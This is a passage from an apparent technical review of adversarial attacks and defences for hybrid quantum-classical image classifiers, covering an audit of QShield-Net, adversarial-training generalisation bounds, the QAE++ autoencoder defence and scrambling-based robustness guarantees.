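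The theorem covers any circuit that encodes each qubit separately and then applies only gates that rearrange bit strings or change phases. It no longer applies if the circuit has a single Hadamard gate added after the encoding. It also does not cover the layered classifiers of Lu and colleagues and of Ajmal and colleagues, because they have further rotations after their entangling gates.

A second, more damaging result is that the circuit's output has the same distribution for a 3 as for a 7, up to a negligible numerical correction. A uniformly random rotation leaves a vector of fixed length pointing in a uniformly random direction, whatever its original direction. The rotation therefore erases any information about the image that the circuit could get from ResNet18's scores.

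That output is concentrated on the first class. The encoding keeps the angles small, so the qubits stay close to |0000⟩, which the software maps to that class. With ten classes, the first class gets at least 77% of the circuit's probability, and about 89% on average when the circuit contains CNOT gates. It is the digit 0 in MNIST and "aeroplane" in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. QShield-Net is therefore a ResNet18 that sometimes mixes in a random vote for the first class.

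The analysis also lets attackers avoid a delay that the April version counted as an extra layer of defence. In that version, even FGSM took more than 148 seconds to generate adversarial examples, but the delay came from simulating the circuit on an ordinary processor, not from measuring gradients on a quantum device. The coin-toss formula needs only a few dozen operations per image.

### Stronger attacks on the same model

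The April tests used PGD with ten steps of 2/255 per pixel. These could change a pixel by at most 20/255, although the MNIST budget allowed 32/255. PGD should be a stronger attack than FGSM, but an ordinary fully connected network kept 36.5% accuracy under ten-step PGD and only 21.3% under one FGSM step, which suggests that the unused budget weakened PGD.

QShield-Net's most impressive results were against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which fooled it on only 10% to 19% of MNIST images, compared with 90% for ResNet18. But this attack searches for the smallest change that works and has no fixed budget, so a rate below 100% means the search stopped too early. The tests limited the attack to five iterations per search stage.

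For the audit, Azimi and colleagues ran 30 attacks on QShield-Net and 11 on ResNet18. Some of the gradient attacks on QShield-Net took 100 steps or more. They also averaged gradients over repeated runs, targeted particular classes, attacked the mixing weight α, and transferred examples from versions of the model with the randomness removed. The table gives success rates on 500 images from each dataset, including OrganAMNIST, which consists of medical scans of abdominal organs. The ranges cover four arrangements of the CNOT gates. In the last column, an image counts as fooled if any attack succeeds.

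| Dataset and model | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet18 | 54.6% | 91.0% | 96.9% |
| MNIST, QShield-Net | 32.9–45.1% | 74.1–85.1% | 93.0–95.6% |
| OrganAMNIST, ResNet18 | 68.4% | 68.8% | 72.8% |
| OrganAMNIST, QShield-Net | 54.4–64.1% | 55.5–65.0% | 62.1–70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 72.4% | 75.9% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-10, QShield-Net | 62.1–66.3% | 63.3–67.3% | 67.8–74.1% |

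On MNIST, the apparent advantage shrinks from 10–22 percentage points to 1–4. Every version of QShield-Net ends with less than 7% accuracy on that dataset, below the 10% that always answering with the same digit would give. A moderate advantage remains on CIFAR-10, but at a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of the standard 8/255.

The model's randomness did not hide its gradient. Averaging ten gradients per step raised PGD's success rate by at most 2.6 percentage points. Azimi and colleagues also prove that such averages are correct. The software doesn't differentiate through the circuit, but this causes no error because the circuit's output doesn't depend on the image.

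Randomness did weaken the Square Attack, which changes random square patches of an image and keeps a change if it makes the model's output worse. Each decision is based on one noisy output, so the attack often keeps the wrong changes. Even with 5,000 queries, it fooled QShield-Net on only 2% to 13% of images across the three datasets, compared with 41% to 72% for versions with a fixed rotation. A gradient-free attack is therefore a good check for masked gradients unless the model's outputs are random.

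### Where the robustness came from

The circuit's vote for the first class helped the models recognise first-class images, though not for any quantum reason. In 10 of the 12 original models, ResNet18 alone recognised at most 26% of these images, while the complete model recognised 72% to 100%. Training produced a shortcut in which the mixing network gives most of the weight for these images to the circuit, whose vote is for the first class regardless of the image.

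An attacker has to change both the mixing weight and ResNet18's answer to get such an image misclassified, and standard attacks are poor at this. An average over all classes would hide that the shortcut accounts for most of QShield-Net's remaining advantage on MNIST. Without the digit 0, QShield-Net is ahead by only 0.8 points, and the confidence interval includes zero.

Azimi and colleagues then retrained the model from scratch with one component changed at a time, keeping the random starts, training data and batch order the same. In one control, they replaced the circuit's output with equal probabilities for every class. In another, they replaced the network that chooses α with a single learned number. Neither control was significantly less robust than QShield-Net on any dataset, and the equal-probability control was significantly more robust on OrganAMNIST.

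This is strong evidence that the circuit contributed no quantum protection. The simulated device noise couldn't have helped either, because it changed the circuit's output probabilities by about one percentage point at most. The advantage on OrganAMNIST and CIFAR-10 extends beyond the first class, so the shortcut can't explain all of it. The noise added to the pixels could plausibly have contributed. On CIFAR-10 its standard deviation is larger than the largest change the attacker can make to a pixel, and any classical network can use the same noise.

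Results also differed between retraining runs. On each dataset, the shortcut appeared in four of five random starts. In the fifth, ResNet18 still recognised most first-class images by itself. The April comparison had used one trained model per design.

The choice of classical baseline also matters. On CIFAR-10, the plain fully connected network kept about 35% accuracy under the original ten-step PGD, while no version of QShield-Net kept more than 29%. The April version set this network aside because its accuracy without an attack was only 48%, against roughly 80% for ResNet18. The fully connected network's higher accuracy under attack shows that beating one classical network is weak evidence for a quantum advantage, though it doesn't make that network the better classifier.

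These findings apply to QShield-Net as designed, and other hybrid models might not fail the same checks. For example, a circuit with a fixed rotation and further gates after the entangling layer could respond to the image in a way that coin tosses can't reproduce.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks the classifier during training and adjusts its parameters to lower the loss on the attacked inputs. The best attack changes whenever the parameters do, so it has to be recomputed throughout training. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, adversarial training helped more than training on random noise.

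A fair test recomputes the attack on the finished classifier, uses inputs kept out of training, and includes attacks stronger than those used in training. Ren and colleagues didn't recompute the attack on their retrained classifier when they tested it.

Good results on attacked training data can be misleading even if the attack is strong. Georgiou and colleagues cite a classical network with 96% accuracy on attacked training images but only 47% on new images attacked in the same way. They find a similar gap in a small simulated quantum classifier, whose training and test losses tend to differ more under attack than without one.

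Their theorem limits this gap. The limit is the usual one for training without an attacker plus an extra term, which shrinks as 1/√m for m training examples. If the attacker can change the quantum state by a trace norm of up to ε and the classifier reads ⟨Z⟩, the extra term is proportional to

ε2ⁿ/√m

for n qubits. With ε = 0.1 and Lu and colleagues' 11,633 training images, this is 0.24 at 8 qubits, ignoring constant factors, and 0.95 at 10. Each extra qubit requires four times as much data to keep the term constant. This is an upper limit, so real classifiers may need far less.

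The result for edited classical data is more favourable, but it depends on the perturbation limit ε. For angle encoding with one layer and each of d features changed by at most ε, the extra term is proportional to (2ε)ᵈ/√m. At ε = 0.3 and d = 20, the factor (2ε)ᵈ is about 0.00004. At ε = 0.6 it is about 38, and it grows with every added feature. The conclusion that the extra term vanishes for high-dimensional data therefore holds in the max norm only if ε is below 0.5, a rotation of one radian in the paper's encoding.

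The theorem compares two losses under the same kind of attack. It doesn't guarantee that either loss is low, or that the classifier withstands an attack that wasn't used in training.

### An autoencoder that can refuse to answer

The defence QAE++, from *Defending Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Perturbations through Quantum Autoencoders*, cleans each image before classification instead of using adversarial training. An encoding circuit compresses the 10-qubit image state into fewer qubits. QAE++ then replaces the other qubits with fresh ones in |0⟩ and runs the encoding circuit backwards to reconstruct the image. Training uses only unattacked images, so a perturbation unlike anything in them may end up in the discarded qubits.

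QAE++ also computes a confidence score by adding the fidelity between the discarded qubits and |0…0⟩ to half the gap between the two highest class outputs. It rejects the image if the score falls below a threshold chosen on separate unattacked images. The table gives percentages for a 100-layer MNIST classifier under FGSM. The classical autoencoder was also trained only on unattacked images.

| ε per pixel | No defence | Classical autoencoder | Quantum autoencoder | QAE++ |
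|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| 0.05 | 46.6 | 73.0 | 75.3 | 75.3 |
| 0.20 | 0.7 | 35.4 | 44.9 | 55.4 |
| 0.30 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 21.8 | 78.1 |

The quantum autoencoder removes part of the perturbation using 120 parameters, while the classical one uses 91,424. But the classical autoencoder did better on Fashion-MNIST with a classifier of the same size.

The last column is suspicious because QAE++ appears to do better as the attack gets stronger. This happens because the scoring counts a rejected image as correct whenever the classifier would have got it wrong. At ε = 0.30, QAE++ rejected 7,003 of 8,000 images. It accepted the other 997 and labelled about half of them (494) correctly. Rejecting every image would have scored 78.2%, slightly more than QAE++ did.

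Rejection can still be useful where a wrong answer is worse than none, but evaluating it requires separate figures for the share of images accepted and the accuracy on those. At ε = 0.05, QAE++ rejected only 2 of the 8,000 attacked images and mislabelled 1,975 of those it accepted. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.30, it accepted 5,511 images and labelled only 4% of them correctly.

The attacks also targeted only the classifier, and the autoencoder then processed the resulting images. An attacker who knows the defence could simulate all 10 qubits, differentiate through both the autoencoder and the classifier, and add a term to keep the confidence score above the threshold. The average score fell from 1.07 on unattacked images to 0.80 on FGSM images at ε = 0.30, and nearly three quarters of that fall came from the discarded qubits. The attacker's main task would therefore be to keep those qubits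 close to |0…0⟩.

Until someone tries such an attack, the results show protection only against attackers who don't know about the autoencoder. Azimi and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which attackers broke seven of nine classical defences that relied on obscured gradients, once they adapted their methods to each defence.

### What circuit scrambling can guarantee

A good set of attacks can still miss an adversarial example, but a proof covers every attack that meets its conditions. Dowling and colleagues prove three kinds of protection, against small, local and universal perturbations.

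The guarantee that applies to FGSM is the one for small perturbations, described earlier. It requires the trace norm of the change to be below |⟨Z⟩|, and it holds even if the attacker knows everything about the circuit. But with one feature per qubit, it weakens as features are added. For an output of 0.56, it covers sign steps of up to about 0.28 with 4 features and only 0.035 with 256.

Protection against local perturbations, which act on only a few qubits, depends on scrambling. A circuit scrambles information when it spreads the effect of a change in one qubit over the whole register. Suppose V is the attacker's operation, U is the classifier's circuit and Z′ = U†ZU is its measurement traced back to the input. The attack changes the output by

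⟨V†Z′V⟩ − ⟨Z′⟩ = ⟨V†(Z′V − VZ′)⟩

If the circuit doesn't connect the attacked qubits to the measured one, V and Z′ commute and the change is zero. For example, suppose each layer connects neighbouring qubits in separate pairs, and the pairing alternates from layer to layer. After three layers, the measured qubit can depend on at most six input qubits. In a 20-qubit register, an attack confined to the other 14 has no effect on the measurement.

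A classifier that is immune to changes in 14 qubits also ignores any useful data they carry. If the connections are weak rather than absent, the classifier loses less of this data but is also less protected.

The opposite property helps against universal perturbations, which apply the same change to every input. Dowling and colleagues prove that a classifier resists them if its dynamics are sufficiently chaotic, which involves strong scrambling. Roughly, the effect of a fixed perturbation then varies so irregularly between inputs that it pushes some outputs towards the threshold and others away from it.

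A designer therefore can't get both protections at full strength from the same circuit. Strong scrambling also makes training harder and can leave outputs so close to the threshold that the guarantee for small perturbations covers almost none of them.

Neither scrambling guarantee applies to an ordinary FGSM attack, so only the margin limits it. The attack isn't local because it usually changes every feature, and it isn't universal because it computes a new perturbation for each input.
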